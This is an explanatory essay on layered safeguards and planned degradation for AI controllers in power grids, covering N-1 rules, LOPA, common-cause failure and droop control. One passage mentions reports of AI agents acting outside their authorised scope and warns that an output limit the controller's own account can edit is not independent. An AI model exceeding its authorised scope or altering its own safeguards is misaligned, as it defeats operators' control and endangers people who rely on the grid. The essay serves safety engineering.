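# Defence in Depth and Graceful Degradation for AI in Power Grids and Other Physical Infrastructure

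## Power-grid control and the two safety principles

Defence in depth and graceful degradation are two principles of safety engineering. Defence in depth means using several successive safeguards, each meant to work when the earlier ones have failed. Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps, so that the essential part of a service continues. Both contrast with single-point protection, which relies on one safeguard and leaves the hazard unchecked if that safeguard fails. Engineers developed both principles for reactors, aircraft and electricity networks, mostly before anyone connected machine learning to physical equipment.

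Defence in depth and graceful degradation now matter for artificial intelligence because the companies that run power grids, waterworks and similar infrastructure use it to forecast demand, sort alarms and, in a few places, control equipment. A wrong output from such a system can move a valve or change what a generator does. The power grid is a good place to begin because its operators have had rules for decades for running it while it is damaged, and because they have so little time to respond when something goes wrong.

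### What an operator must keep within limits

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power stations must produce at every moment what customers draw, plus losses. The grid's frequency shows whether they do. Generators turn in step at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the rotating machines supply the missing energy and slow down, so the frequency falls across the whole connected grid. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises.

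Voltage is a more local limit. Equipment tolerates only a band around its rated voltage, and generators disconnect automatically when the voltage strays too far, as many did when it ran too high in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. The last limit is line loading. Current heats a line, and a hot line sags and can touch a tree. Relays, devices that detect a fault and open a circuit breaker, then take the line out of service. Its power shifts at once onto the remaining lines and may overload one of those too, which is how a local fault becomes a cascade.

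The speed of all this is easiest to see with numbers. Consider an isolated grid with 5,000 MW of demand, where one hydroelectric plant supplies 600 MW. A learned controller (one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote) sets the plant's output. One evening a flow measurement freezes. From the stale reading the controller computes a surplus that does not exist, and it sends the plant a new set-point, the output level the plant must move to, of 100 MW. The figures are invented, but the physics is standard. After a sudden shortfall the frequency changes at the rate

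df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the total rating of the running machines, and H the number of seconds for which their stored energy of rotation could supply that rating. With S at 5,000 MW and H at 4 seconds, an instant loss of 500 MW lowers the frequency by 0.625 Hz every second. A hydro plant takes a little time to close its gates. If it sheds 20 MW per second and nothing else responds, the frequency passes 49 Hz after about nine seconds and 47.5 Hz after about fourteen. Around that second value European power stations may disconnect to save their turbines, which makes the shortfall worse.

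A grid sixty times larger would lose frequency sixty times more slowly after the same error, but everyone connected to it would share the disturbance. Gridradar's *Frequency of continental UCTE grid drops to 49,8 Hz* reports that when the frequency of the continental European grid dipped in January 2019, it measured 49.789 Hz in Spain and 49.802 Hz in southern Germany at almost the same moment.

### Operating states and the N-1 rule

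A grid operator's work depends on whether the system is within all its limits or its lines are tripping. In 1967 the engineer Tomas Dy Liacco built a theory of grid control on this distinction, with three operating states: preventive, emergency and restorative. *Operating under stress and strain* (Fink and Carlsen, 1978) defined control objectives for various levels and types of emergency, and its five-state scheme became standard.

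The scheme classifies the grid by whether supply meets all demand and whether every frequency, voltage and line flow is within its limit. In the normal state, the grid meets both conditions with margin to spare. In the alert state, it still meets both, but the margin is too small to withstand the next failure. In the emergency state, at least one limit is violated, but customers still have power. Fink and Carlsen called the state in which neither condition is met "in extremis"; the grid is then breaking apart. In the restorative state, the surviving equipment is back within its limits and operators are reconnecting customers.

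European rules use nearly the same system states: normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a transmission system can count as normal only while voltage and power flows are within their security limits and the frequency meets set criteria. The definitions collected in EUR-Lex's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* define a blackout as the end of operation in part or all of the transmission system. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2021) reports that the European operators' association ENTSO-E counts the complete loss of monitoring and control tools among the grounds for an emergency, which matters for anything run by computer. A grid can therefore be in an emergency even if no line is overloaded.

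The N-1 rule separates the normal state from the alert state. It requires a grid to withstand the loss of any one major component without breaching its limits. Control-room software simulates the loss of each line, transformer and large generator in turn, repeatedly throughout the day. If a simulated loss would cause an overload that no available remedy could fix, the grid is in the alert state, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

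The rule covers a single loss. *Extraordinary events* traces how a grid can go from a first failure to a blackout. The first failure moves the system into the alert or the emergency state. Weak remedial action or a second independent failure then worsens its condition. Lines and generators trip in fast succession, the grid splits or loses a large block of supply or demand, and the separated parts have too much or too little generation. If control also fails in those parts, the result is a partial or total blackout. Operators can intervene at several points, but they have much less time once the fast tripping begins.

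In the invented case, an operator who follows the N-1 rule keeps enough reserve to replace the largest single source, the 600 MW plant, which is also enough to cover a wrong set-point that removes 500 MW. The rule offers much less protection if the same learned controller sets ten plants, because one frozen measurement could then produce ten wrong set-points together. This is a common-cause failure, in which several things fail at once because of something they share.

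### Control layers, and where AI sits on them

Grid control consists of layered mechanisms that work at different speeds. The times below are typical orders of magnitude and vary from grid to grid.

| Typical time | What acts | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds | Protective relays and circuit breakers | Disconnect a faulted line or machine |
| A few seconds to half a minute | Governors on individual generators | Raise or lower output as the frequency moves, to halt the change |
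| Half a minute to several minutes | The central load-frequency controller | Return frequency and cross-border flows to their planned values |
| Minutes to an hour | Control-room staff | Shift generation, switch lines, restore the N-1 margin |
| Hours to a day ahead | Planners and markets | Forecast demand, schedule plants and reserves |

Control-room staff cannot take part in the processes in the first two rows of the table. A governor measures the speed of its own machine and needs no outside signal, so it keeps working when the network, the control centre or an AI has failed.

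AI is used mostly in the slower layers. Six system operators, from Australia, California, Texas, Ireland, Denmark and Great Britain, compared their uses of AI in September 2024, and most were still exploring the techniques, according to ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024). Forecasting is the most established use. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes models that predict demand, wind and solar output or transformer failures, and others that use sensor data to detect faults. It also reports that researchers have studied deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for load-frequency control, battery dispatch and network switching, which are tasks in the faster layers.

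AI can also be classified by its position in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or directly control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places predictive models typically in the operational layers, from field devices up to the supervision of a whole site, and large language models typically in the business networks above. Some modern local controllers, which sit next to the physical process, run small pre-trained models for jobs such as detecting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state.

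Who acts on the software's output matters more for safety than where the software runs. In advisory use, a person decides whether to act on the output, while in closed-loop use the output changes the equipment directly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, is about advisory software that gives operators recommendations so that they can decide faster at critical moments. California's grid operator is testing another advisory tool, an assistant that helps staff work through outage reports.

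Closed-loop examples are fewer and harder to interpret. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry still approaches fully autonomous optimisation with caution, but they present Entergy Louisiana as a success, where a system has "reportedly" prevented 536 outages by rerouting power and isolating problems automatically. Much of what they describe there, however, is closer to advice, because the system forecasts which transformers are about to fail so that crews can replace them. Their account of wildfire detection in California shows how a system regarded as a detector can gain control over supply. When the model flags a line as a fire risk, the flag can trigger the line's disconnection, so a wrong flag can leave people without electricity.

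### Five levels of defence

The fullest statement of defence in depth comes from nuclear power. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, distinguishes barriers from levels of defence. A water-cooled reactor has four physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel itself, its cladding, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment. The barriers themselves need protection, which the levels of defence provide. Early practice had three levels. Operating experience, research on severe accidents, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl extended the idea to severe accidents and to emergency response outside the plant.

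Defence in depth now has five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails. The IAEA still uses them to assess nuclear plants, as in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). The grid column in this table is an analogy and has no official standing.

| Level | Objective at a nuclear plant | Grid counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | N-1 margins, tested software, limits on how far and how fast a controller may move a plant |
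| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Governors, load-frequency control, alarms, checks on the learned controller |
| 3 | Control accidents that the designers planned for | Protective relays, automatic load shedding |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Splitting the grid into islands, disconnecting whole districts by hand |
| 5 | Mitigate the effects of a large radioactive release | Backup generators at hospitals and waterworks, restart after a blackout |

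Load shedding, at the third level, is the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays disconnect customers in blocks as the frequency falls past fixed thresholds. Norway's scheme, as of 2012, started below 48.7 Hz and could disconnect up to 7,000 MW of demand. Load shedding serves defence in depth as one more safeguard and graceful degradation as a planned loss of service. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines the state it aims for as a stable state of a power system in which some of the load goes unmet. A grid that falls to supplying 90 percent of its customers has degraded gracefully only if it holds there instead of continuing to a total blackout.

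INSAG-10 sets conditions on defence in depth that also apply well to learned controllers. Independence between levels is a key element, because two levels that the same fault can disable protect against that fault no better than one. Having several levels does not justify operating without one of them, so an operator could not switch off an AI's monitor on the grounds that load shedding is still available. Nor do measures for severe accidents excuse poor design at earlier levels. INSAG-10, written in 1996, also lists software reliability among the factors that probabilistic methods struggle to measure, and concludes that the design itself must limit the influence of these factors. It was referring to ordinary code, and a trained model is even harder to assess because nobody wrote down its rules.

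The group expected plant staff to have time to diagnose a severe accident and restore lost functions, because most such accidents develop relatively slowly in a reactor. This assumption does not carry over to a grid, which can go from first fault to collapse in less time than it takes to read an alarm list. The grid's second and third levels of defence therefore have to be largely automatic, and people must contribute mostly before or after the event.

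### The wrong set-point, past one barrier and past several

In the frozen-measurement example, the learned controller orders a plant to drop from 600 MW to 100 MW. If the grid's only safeguard were a software check that every set-point lies between zero and the plant's maximum, the order would pass, because 100 MW is within that range. The check would be working as designed, since it was built only to catch impossible values. If the same controller had also used the stale reading to schedule the evening's reserve, and had scheduled none, nothing would stop the frequency from falling to 47.5 Hz in fourteen seconds. The remaining generators would then disconnect, and all 5,000 MW of demand would lose power. No real transmission grid relies on one range check, but a grid could drift towards that condition if one system took over scheduling, dispatch and checking.

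If the same grid has defence in depth, the first level is a fixed rule that lets the controller change the plant's output by at most 50 MW in five minutes. The rule reduces the ordered cut from 500 MW to 50 MW, and customers notice nothing.

Suppose a configuration error has disabled that rule. The plant starts to close its gates and the frequency dips. Governors elsewhere raise output within seconds. The system has 600 MW of reserve, enough to cover the whole shortfall, and the frequency settles a little below 50 Hz. Meanwhile, a switching monitor, which decides when control passes between the learned controller and a simpler one, detects that the plant is cutting output while the frequency is falling. It switches the plant to the simpler controller. The grid has used up most of its reserve and is in the alert state, but everyone still has power.

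Suppose also that the reserve is short that evening and only 300 MW arrives, leaving a gap of 200 MW. The frequency keeps falling until relays disconnect blocks of customers that add up to at least 200 MW, about 4 percent of demand. The other 96 percent is still supplied. If the relays disconnect too little, operators or automatic schemes can split the grid and save the parts that have enough generation of their own. If that fails too, hospitals run on diesel generators while engineers restart the grid piece by piece.

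The consequences get worse at each step, from none, to a thinner margin, to outages for 4 percent of customers, to outages across whole regions. The outcome depends heavily on what the levels share. A switching monitor that read the frozen flow measurement would compute the same false surplus as the controller it supervises, and so would fail to detect the error. The governors avoid this error because each measures only the speed of its own shaft.

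Something close to this happened in Europe, without any AI. At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a measurement froze on four lines between Germany and Austria, so the automatic load-frequency controller on the German side received wrong data. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) found that the frequency of the whole continental grid ran about 0.03 Hz low on average until 11 January. According to ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*, such an offset is usually harmless by itself but becomes dangerous in combination with another event. That event came on the evening of 10 January, when power stations changed output at the turn of the hour, as scheduled, and the frequency dipped further. Europe sees this kind of dip regularly, but this one was unusually large.

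The two deviations added up. ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019) puts the time in the alert range at nine seconds and maintains that security of supply was never in danger. Reserves across the continent responded, and industrial customers in France whose contracts allowed interruptions temporarily lost supply. This was graceful degradation in its mildest form. The later layers of defence held, but detection did much worse. The controller acted on the bad reading for more than a day before the dip, and investigators identified when the error began only afterwards, from recorded data. Because the controller followed fixed rules, engineers could at least reconstruct what it had done with the false number. A learned controller would have been just as exposed to the frozen measurement, and its response would have been harder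 to predict.

### Why "switch it off" is seldom a safe state

Many machines can be designed to be fail-safe, meaning that they move to a harmless state when something breaks. For example, a train stops if it loses pressure in its brake pipe, and a stopped train is usually safe. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a failure, perhaps at a lower level. An aircraft in flight needs a fail-operational design because it cannot stop where it is.

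A grid contains both kinds. Its parts are mostly fail-safe. A relay that disconnects a damaged transformer protects the transformer and the people near it, and the N-1 rule exists so that the rest of the grid can bear the loss. The grid as a whole cannot shut down safely, because water pumps, hospital equipment, traffic signals and mobile networks all run on it, and backup batteries and fuel last for hours or days. Even the nuclear plant, with its five levels of defence, needs electricity to cool its fuel after shutdown, and INSAG-10 lists the loss of electrical supply among the multiple failures that a plant must be able to withstand. Operators also cannot simply turn a dead grid back on, since most power stations need outside power to start. *The Future of Electric Power in the United States* (2021), by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, notes that the grid's computer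 control systems also run around the clock and that even a short loss of them can have serious consequences.

A reactor operator can give up production to protect the public, but a grid operator protects the public by keeping the power on. In a failure, the sensible aim for a grid operator is to lose as little supply as possible, disconnecting first the customers who can best do without it.

Switching off the AI is different from switching off the grid, though people who talk about an off-switch sometimes confuse the two. An advisory system can usually be switched off with little immediate disruption, provided that staff can still do the work themselves. With a closed-loop system, the effect depends on what replaces it. In the invented case, cutting power to the learned controller one second after the bad order does not help, because the plant already has its instruction and keeps closing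 its gates towards 100 MW until it receives a better one. That new order has to come from the fallback controller, a simpler, well-tested controller that takes over when the learned one is not trusted. The fallback controller must already be running, with its own measurements, when it is needed.

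## Reliability theory: several safeguards compared with one

Engineers use reliability theory to estimate how often equipment fails, what happens when it does, and how much protection a second or third safeguard adds. The added protection depends mostly on whether the safeguards fail separately or together.

### When failure chances multiply

Suppose a dangerous command has to get past two safeguards. Let E₁ be the event that safeguard 1 fails to stop it, and E₂ the event that safeguard 2 fails. The chance that both fail is

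Pr(E₁ and E₂) = Pr(E₁) × Pr(E₂ | E₁)

where Pr(E₂ | E₁) means the chance of E₂ given that E₁ has happened. This equation always holds. If a failure of safeguard 1 tells an engineer nothing about the state of safeguard 2, then Pr(E₂ | E₁) is simply Pr(E₂), and the chance of a double failure is the product of the two separate chances. Repeating the step for n safeguards gives p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Multiplying that by the number of dangerous commands in a year gives the expected number of accidents a year.

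Layers are attractive because the chance that independent safeguards all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. Two independent safeguards that each miss one command in 20 will together miss only one in 400. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen call two items positively dependent when the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. The chance that both fail is then larger than the product. In the extreme case, safeguard 2 fails whenever safeguard 1 does, so it adds nothing, however good its own record.

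### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical engineers routinely calculate this product using layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Several companies, including Dow, developed the method in the 1990s, partly to decide how reliable an automatic shutdown system had to be. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, think that engineers have probably done several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell are two of the method's originators and now work as consultants. British fuel depots adopted LOPA after December 2005, when a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overfilled and the resulting vapour cloud exploded.

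*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets out the steps. Analysts choose one harmful outcome, list the events that could start it, and estimate how often each occurs. They multiply each frequency by the chance that each protection layer fails when needed. If the result is above the target, they add or improve a layer and calculate again. In one example, staff open the wrong valves in one fuel transfer out of 200. With 50 transfers a year, that makes 0.25 errors a year, or one potential overfill every four years if nothing else intervenes. A layer that fails one time in ten when needed would reduce the overfill rate to 0.025 a year.

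Chambers's main point is that analysts must add up all the starting events, because those who look only at the worst one end up with too little protection. For an AI that controls a power station, these events would include frozen sensors, gaps in the training data, mistyped targets and intruders. Some layers would work against one of these but not another.

The calculation is only as reliable as the rules for which safeguards may be counted. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, sets four conditions, which Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, apply to the safety studies that fuel depots submitted after Buncefield. A layer must address a specific hazardous event, and it must be independent of the other layers and of the initiating event. Its designers must have dealt with random and systematic faults, and the plant must be able to test it regularly.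 A layer must also be complete, meaning that it can "detect – think – do", as slides from the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) put it. Many depots had claimed an independent alarm as a layer but described only the sensor and the alarm, leaving out the person who had to respond and the means of stopping the fuel.

In practice the independence condition removes a lot of apparent protection:

- A high-level alarm that takes its reading from the tank gauge earns no credit when a faulty gauge causes the overfill.
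- An ordinary control system can count as a layer only if it did not cause the event, and even then for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. Nor may analysts assume that it fails dangerously less than about once in eleven years.
- Bridges and colleagues allow analysts to count a work group, such as one operating shift, only once in a scenario.
- They also reject the practice of splitting one shutdown system into two on paper. The split gives a better figure because it leaves out the computer that both halves use.

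Bridges and colleagues hold that if the layers are not independent, analysts cannot use LOPA at all and must draw a fault tree or an event tree, diagrams that trace how particular failures combine. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, however, argues that giving full credit to partly dependent layers may be too optimistic, but ignoring the protection they provide is too pessimistic.

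Under these rules, a confidence score that a learned controller computes for its own command earns no credit, because the controller caused the fault. A control-room shift that both approves the AI's commands and answers the alarms counts as one safeguard. The eleven-year limit also suggests that one dangerous command a year, the rate in the example below, is not too high an assumption for software that is harder to test than ordinary control code.

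LOPA's numbers carry over to AI less well than its rules do. The method is designed to estimate risk only to the right order of magnitude, and its failure data come from valves, gauges and plant operators. The Health and Safety Laboratory considers it poorly suited to complex systems, where many failures depend on one another, and a grid with AI in its control loops is such a system.

### One strong barrier against three weaker ones

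Suppose an AI issues one dangerous command a year, and any that gets past every barrier causes an accident. A single barrier that misses one in 1,000 of these commands would allow an average of 0.001 accidents a year. Three independent barriers that each miss one in 20 would allow 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, one-eighth as many, even though each fails 50 times as often as the single barrier.

Now let the three barriers have something in common. The usual way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits the failures of each barrier into an independent part and a common part, and β is the common share. When a common failure occurs, the model assumes that all the barriers fail together. With p as the failure chance of one barrier, three barriers fail together with a chance of about

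βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If a tenth of each barrier's failures are common to all three, this comes to 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.045³, or 0.005 + 0.00009.

| Barriers | Accidents a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| One, fails once in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Three, each fails once in 20, independent | 0.000125 | 8,000 years |
| Three, each fails once in 20, a tenth of failures common | 0.0051 | about 200 years |
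| Four, each fails once in 20, a tenth of failures common | 0.0050 | about 200 years |

With common failures included, the three barriers together are about five times as likely to fail as the single strong one. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from these common failures, so a fourth barrier of the same kind makes almost no difference. In this model, the chance that all the barriers fail together can never fall below βp. When β is 0.1, adding barriers can therefore reduce the chance of failure to no less than a tenth of that of one barrier alone.

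The three barriers beat the strong one only if β is below about 1.8 percent. A checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, gives values from 0.5 to 5 percent for the logic units that make decisions and from 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for devices such as valves. The break-even value lies inside both ranges, so which option is better depends on the equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report that critics find many of the checklist's questions ambiguous and its scores somewhat arbitrary. The checklist deals with hardware and conventional design practice, and engineers have little field data from which to estimate β even for ordinary software. For two learned models with the same training data, a β of 10 percent could well be too low.

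The model errs in the other direction when a common cause disables only two of the three barriers. The 0.0051 is therefore best treated as a warning that the benefit of layers can disappear quickly.

The single barrier's one-in-1,000 figure is hard to prove. To show with 95 percent confidence that a barrier misses no more than one dangerous command in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials without a miss. To show that it misses no more than one in 20, they need about 60, which is a good practical reason to build protection from several modest barriers. But 60 trials on each barrier separately do not measure how often the barriers fail together. To demonstrate one in 1,000 for the whole set without assuming that they fail independently, a team has to test the barriers together, which again takes about 3,000 trials.

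### What safeguards around an AI may share

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which exposes several items to that fault. If ice blocks a flow sensor that both the controller and its monitor read, the ice is the root cause and the shared sensor is the coupling factor. Their list of coupling factors includes common design, software, procedures, location and staff. The table below extends this list to the safeguards around a learned controller.

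| What they share | How one fault can defeat several safeguards | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A frozen reading misleads the controller, its monitor and the alarm | Separate instruments, preferably for a different quantity |
| Network | An outage or intrusion stops alarms and the operator's override together | Protection that acts on local measurements |
| Training data | Every model lacks examples of the same rare condition | A fixed rule or a physical calculation |
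| Model family | Models with the same design or base model make similar errors | A different kind of method |
| Supplier | One faulty update reaches the controller and its monitor | Another supplier, or updates on different dates |
| Maintenance staff | One crew repeats a calibration mistake on every instrument | Different crews or different days |

A second AI model that checks the first costs little to add, but it may share four or more of these six things with the model it checks. Regulators have met a similar problem with people. Chambers and Pearson describe a depot where one operator read a tank gauge and another confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The depot's study assigned each operator an error chance of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. Specialists in human error objected that two people working together at one site are likely to depend on each other.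 They also thought 0.001 was very low for either person without strong evidence. The official guidance warns that a second check may not reduce the overall chance of error significantly, and sometimes adds nothing.

Two models that never exchange a message can still fail together, because the same commands are hard for both. In a hypothetical example, nine out of ten dangerous commands arise in familiar conditions, where each model catches all of them. The tenth arises in conditions that the training data did not cover, where each model misses half. Each model therefore misses one dangerous command in 20 overall. Someone who tested them separately and multiplied the two rates would expect the pair to miss one in 400. But if their misses in the unfamiliar conditions are independent, the pair misses one in 40 (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025), so adding the second model halves the number of accidents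 instead of cutting it by a factor of 20. If both models miss the same half, the second prevents no accidents. The same pattern will appear wherever difficulty varies from case to case and the checkers find the same cases difficult.

Chambers and Pearson also warn that when two failure databases show an identical value, it was often copied from one to the other, so the match doesn't confirm it. Agreement between two models trained on the same records deserves similar suspicion.

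Diversity helps because the checkers then tend to fail on different cases. They can differ in their method or in the quantity they measure, and preferably in both. Replacing a second model with a physical calculation changes the method, but doesn't help if the calculation uses the same frozen flow reading. A second model that uses the reservoir level avoids the frozen sensor, but may have the same gap in its training. A fixed rule that blocks any cut in output while the grid's frequency is falling needs neither the flow reading nor training data. It covers less, though, because it would allow a command that overloads a line without disturbing the frequency. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity, despite its high score in the IEC 61508 checklist, because mixed equipment is more complex and staff make more mistakes when they service it.

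Independence also depends on who can alter a safeguard. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, includes access security and management of change among the core attributes of protection layers. Reports in 2026 described AI agents acting outside their authorised scope, so a safeguard that the AI can reach may not count as independent. A relay with settings that someone can change only by visiting the substation is a much better candidate than an output limit stored in a file that the controller's own account can edit. Management of change matters because a supplier may retrain the controller every few months, and test results for a barrier against last year's version may not hold for this year's.

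### The argument that safeguards can make things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan thought that adding a safeguard could do harm. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) summarises Perrow's Normal Accident Theory, which classifies systems by their complexity and by how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in sequences that operators do not expect and cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so fast that people have little chance to intervene. Systems that are both are prone to accidents, and power grids were Perrow's prime example of tight coupling. Every new safeguard adds parts and connections, which create new ways for failures to combine. Sagan, who studied accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, added that backups can hide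 faults and encourage people to rely on each other's vigilance.

Failure data from chemical plants show how added parts can undermine a safeguard. A pressure relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Plants often put isolation valves on either side of it, and if someone leaves one closed, the relief valve cannot relieve the pressure. Bridges and colleagues report that, in several companies' studies, relief valves failed on between 0.1 and 2 percent of demands, while the chance of finding an isolation valve wrongly closed was 1 to 4 percent, even when it was tagged to stay open. The added valve was often a bigger danger than failure of the relief valve itself. Added complexity may also weaken grid protection. In *Defense-in-Depth Security for Industrial Control Systems*, Smith, Kipp and colleagues (2016) warn that adding centralised management functions to protection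 devices makes them more complex, easier to attack and easier to misconfigure. They work for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes protective relays, and base the warning on engineering judgement, without failure counts.

Hidden faults are harder to count. Bridges and colleagues treat every discovery of a failed layer as a near miss, and believe a healthy industry would report 20 to 100 near misses for each loss, but the actual ratio is about two. Most of the companies they deal with also have no programme to test whether staff respond correctly to critical alarms. When a measurement froze on the European grid in January 2019, other controls absorbed the error for more than a day, and nobody noticed it. Chambers and Pearson consulted specialists who list complacency and over-reliance on others among the reasons an operator's reliability varies from hour to hour.

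Even small effects of this kind matter in the three-barrier example. Suppose a fourth barrier runs on the same computer as the others and raises the common share of failures from 10 to 11 percent. The accident rate rises from 0.0051 to 0.0055 a year, so the extra barrier makes the plant slightly less safe. Or suppose the three barriers really are independent, but having them makes everyone a little careless, and each barrier fails once in 10 times instead of once in 20. The accident rate is then 0.1³, or 0.001 a year, and the three barriers no longer have an advantage over the single strong one.

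Safeguards also act when they should not, and LOPA's accident figure does not include these false activations. If an AI issues a command every five minutes and each barrier wrongly blocks one safe command in 1,000, a single barrier causes about 105 false blocks a year and three cause about 315. A false shutdown at a chemical plant mostly costs money, but a false disconnection on a grid is a small version of the harm the barrier is meant to prevent.

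### Two replies

High-reliability theory came from researchers who studied organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. Perrow had argued that complex systems need decentralised control, because only people close to the equipment can understand an unexpected failure, while tightly coupled systems need strict central control, because there is no time for discussion. A system with both properties therefore seemed impossible to organise well. But the researchers found that organisations can combine both kinds of control. Local staff have authority to detect hazards and respond quickly, while the centre keeps an overview and coordinates. These organisations also train people for rare events and shift authority to whoever has the relevant knowledge.

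This reply is strong where skilled people run the system, but weaker where software replaces them. Gazos and colleagues point out that an AI controller cannot improvise a truly new action, or hand authority to someone except in ways its designers provided for. The people who design, test and retrain the controller would have to adopt the habits that made those organisations reliable.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, treats safety as a problem of control over the whole system. Every controller, human or automated, relies on a process model, which is its representation of the state of what it controls. Accidents become more likely as this model becomes less accurate. In her view, hazards can also build up through feedback between components that all work as designed. The product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ has no term for such an accident because no barrier has failed.

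Leveson's approach gives no accident rate to compare with the 0.0051, so a grid company can't use it to decide whether three barriers are enough. It instead tests whether each proposed safeguard gives some controller a more accurate picture of the grid or enforces a limit that nothing else enforces. An independent flow sensor passes this test, but another model that reads the old sensor does not. Perrow and Sagan's objection is a strong one against safeguards like that model, and much weaker against a few simple safeguards with their own measurements.

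### Five descriptors for AI in microgrids

Gazos and colleagues bring the three theories together and apply them to microgrids, small local networks that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. They describe a system by five properties:

- whether its behaviour is linear or complex
- whether its coupling is tight or loose
- whether control is central or decentralised
- how much conditions and equipment change
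- how well its controllers can adapt

They then ask how AI would alter these properties in three functions of a microgrid.

AI forecasting loosens the coupling because a better prediction of demand gives operators and other controllers time to choose a response before the load changes. But several other functions depend on the forecast, so an error can spread to all of them. Neural networks' estimates of their own uncertainty are also unreliable, and a forecast that is too low but given with high confidence can bring down the grid.

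Fault detection involves a sharper trade-off. A learned detector can recognise types of fault that conventional methods ignore. But larger models take longer to compute, and disturbances develop quickly in a microgrid because it has little rotating mass to slow them down. Gazos and colleagues conclude that a central AI detector would need simpler and faster local devices alongside it, which would add more interactions. Each new solar installation also changes the layout of the network, so engineers must retrain the model, and each retraining could introduce errors.

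The third function is energy management, which coordinates generators, batteries and demand. If one central controller does all of this, its failure can stop the whole microgrid. Local controllers avoid that single point of failure but rely on a communication network to coordinate with each other.

Gazos and colleagues find that when AI performs all three functions at once, one unreliable model could start a cascade, because the energy manager relies on the forecast and the fault detector, and both of those rely on the energy manager. The research papers they reviewed considered each function in isolation and did not discuss this risk. Treating the functions separately is the same error as multiplying the layers' failure probabilities without checking what the layers share. The remedies Gazos and colleagues propose include an up-to-date map of the dependencies between modules and a conventionally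 programmed controller that can take over. The takeover depends on a sound switching design.

This was a desk study by three sociologists and two computer scientists. They read papers from 2015 to July 2022, when AI in microgrids was still mostly limited to simulations and experiments, and worked out the vulnerabilities in discussion. They did not measure failure rates or examine accidents. A designer can use the five descriptors to see where a common cause may lie, but would need tests and operating records to estimate β. A microgrid is also an easier case than a national grid in one respect, because it can often draw on the main grid when its own control fails.

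## Theory of emergency control: the case for simplicity and its limits

Gazos and colleagues want a conventionally programmed controller as a backup for AI in microgrids. It would be less capable than the AI it replaces, but many control engineers would see that as an advantage, because they hold that emergency control should be simpler than normal control. Simpler here means depending on fewer measurements, communication links, computations and human judgements.

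A control can meet this condition and still be powerful. A load-shedding relay cuts off a whole district using one frequency reading and a stored threshold. A text message asking 10,000 households to use less electricity is much gentler, but it depends on the phone network, a current list of numbers and each household's decision to comply.

### Droop control

Most governors follow a rule called droop control. When the frequency falls, the generator raises its output in proportion, and when the frequency rises, it lowers its output. The droop setting is the percentage change in frequency that would move the unit through its whole output range. The extra power is

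ΔP = P × (f₀ − f) / (s × f₀)

where P is the unit's rated output, f₀ the nominal frequency, f the measured frequency and s the droop. Take a 100 MW unit with 4 percent droop on a 50 Hz grid. If the frequency falls to 49.8 Hz, the unit adds 100 × 0.2 / (0.04 × 50) = 10 MW. The governor needs one measurement, the speed of its own shaft, and no communication.

Real governors ignore very small frequency deviations, within a range called the deadband. The droop equation in *Impact of DER Communication Delay in AGC* (2021) subtracts the deadband from the deviation, so with a deadband of 0.02 Hz the unit would add 9 MW. A unit also can't exceed its capacity, so if this one is already running at 95 MW, it can add only 5 MW.

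Fifty such units with spare capacity would together add 500 MW, the whole shortfall in the frozen-measurement example. They can do this without exchanging messages because the frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the grid. *Design and Stability of Load-Side Primary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (2013) describes droop control as "completely decentralized". Droop control leaves the grid at 49.8 Hz until the slower central load-frequency controller brings it back to 50 Hz.

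Suppose a central AI dispatcher had to produce the same 500 MW.
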